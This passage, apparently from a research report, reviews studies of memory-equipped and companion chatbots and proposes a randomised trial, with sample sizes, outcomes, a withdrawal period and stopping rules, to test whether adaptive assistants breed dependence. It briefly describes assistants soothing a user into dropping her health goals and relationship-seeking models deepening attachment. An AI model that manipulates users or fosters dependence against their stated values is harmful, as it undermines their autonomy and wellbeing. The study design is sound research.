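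Some smaller differences did appear. People whose assistant had memory accepted more of the plausible suggestions, by 0.17 standard deviations, and the number of personal details they revealed rose faster from day to day. People whose assistant had memory or no personalisation became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those whose assistant used a survey profile mostly did not. The findings about plausible suggestions and personal details came from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of tests, so they need to be replicated.

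On the first day, people in the memory group were less willing to take the assistant's advice than people in the control group, even though the assistant had nothing to remember yet. It had already been instructed to personalise its answers, which may have caused the difference. Anyone designing such a trial therefore risks attributing to memory an effect that may come from the instructions.

In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a stress-management chatbot remembered data from a wearable device. Its users wrote more about their bodies than users of a version without that memory, but they didn't use significantly more words about distress or emotion. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, found that a wellbeing app improved users' wellbeing compared with a control group. This suggests that some AI products can help, even though the month-long trial of relationship-seeking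 models found no health benefits. But the app trial tested the whole product, so it can't show how much any adaptation contributed.

These results count against the idea that remembering past conversations is enough to make most people dependent within a few weeks. They provide much less evidence about an assistant that has adapted for a year. In the two large trials that varied memory, the assistant used summaries of a few short conversations on set topics. Neither trial tested model weights trained for each user or a system that keeps learning from how a person reacts.

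### A trial that would isolate adaptation

A better trial would compare four groups and assign people to them at random:

| Group | What people receive | What a comparison with the row above shows |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Nothing new, though they may keep using other AI products | – |
| No memory | An assistant that starts afresh each time | The effect of having the assistant |
| Fixed profile | The same assistant with a profile they wrote at the start | The effect of personalisation |
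| Adaptive | The same assistant, which starts with such a profile and keeps updating what it knows | The effect of continued adaptation |

All three assistants should use the same model and the same instructions on tone and personalisation, which avoids the problem from the first day of the Google DeepMind trial. The fixed profile will slowly go out of date, so part of any benefit in the adaptive group will come from having current information. A developer that wants to use per-user weights should add a fifth group for them, because results for stored text may not apply to weights.

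**Size.** Researchers usually express the difference between two groups in standard deviations, written d. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 1.28)² / d²

people. For d = 0.2, that is 525. If a fifth of the participants drop out, the trial has to start with about 660 per group, or 2,600 in total. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many. Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of 0.3, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

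Participants should have the assistant for six months and use it as much or as little as they like, for any purpose. Adaptation may change how much they use it, so a daily quota would hide part of the effect. The researchers should keep everyone in their original group for the comparison, including people who stop using the assistant. Comparing heavy users with light ones would leave the cause uncertain, as it did in the ChatGPT trial.

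The trial should also follow up with participants after a year, as *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) did for an earlier experiment in which people had used chatbots daily for five weeks. Some participants will have stopped using the assistant by then. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which measured social chatbot users' wellbeing at two points in time, includes an analysis of only those who had continued. Such an analysis can miss people who quit because the chatbot harmed them or because they lost interest, so the trial should pay participants to answer even if they have stopped using the assistant.

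**Outcomes.** Before anyone is assigned to a group, participants should write down what matters to them, which decisions they want to make themselves and which skills they want to keep. Sharma and colleagues couldn't see people's values in a transcript, but a trial can ask. The researchers can then measure:

- *beliefs*, with factual questions about subjects the person has had to decide on, answered without AI;
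- *value judgements*, by asking people to weigh up realistic dilemmas alone, and having raters who don't know their group compare the answers with what they first wrote;
- *actions*, by asking a month after a real decision whether the person stands by it and whether it fits what they said mattered;
- *dependence*, with a standard questionnaire and by observing what people do when the assistant is unavailable.

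The researchers should choose one main outcome in advance, because if they test twenty, one will probably look significant by chance. How well people's actions match their stated values is a good candidate. They should also record loneliness, time with other people and the skills each person wanted to keep. They can ask about satisfaction but shouldn't count it as success, since the version of Alice whom the assistant soothed would give it the top rating.

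People's values will change in every group, so a change alone is not a sign of harm. If many more people like Alice give up their health goals in the adaptive group than in the fixed-profile group, adaptation is the likely cause of the difference. Researchers can't tell from the trial which of these people would have changed anyway, but they can ask them whether they welcome the change and check whether their earlier statements suggest they would have welcomed it then.

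**A period without the system.** After six months, a random half of the people in each assistant group should lose access for four weeks while the other half continue. Comparing the halves separates the effect of losing the assistant from the effect of time. This matters because the benefits of an assistant may not outlast its use. In *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, the benefits for mildly distressed users mostly lasted only for the day, and their mood then worsened after use.

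During a break from the system, researchers should check whether participants can still do the tasks they wanted to keep doing themselves, how they feel, and whether they turn to friends or another chatbot. They should distinguish missing a convenience, such as a calendar, from being unable to make everyday decisions, such as what to eat. Participants should know about the break before they join the study, have a person to contact during it, and be free to end it early. The number who end it early is also a useful result.

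**Stopping.** A board independent of the developer should review the data every four weeks. It should have the power to act on three rules, written before the trial starts:

1. If a participant shows signs of a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, a trained person contacts them the same day and can end their use of the assistant.
2. If a death, hospital admission or other serious harm may be linked to the assistant, the board pauses that group at once, without waiting for statistical proof.
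3. If average wellbeing in one assistant group falls clearly below that in the group with no assistant, the board stops that group. It should use a strict threshold, such as p < 0.001, because repeated checks at the usual 5% level would make a false alarm much more likely.

The board shouldn't treat people's liking for the adaptive assistant as a reason to end the trial early. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants liked the relationship-seeking models most at the beginning, before their attachment had grown.
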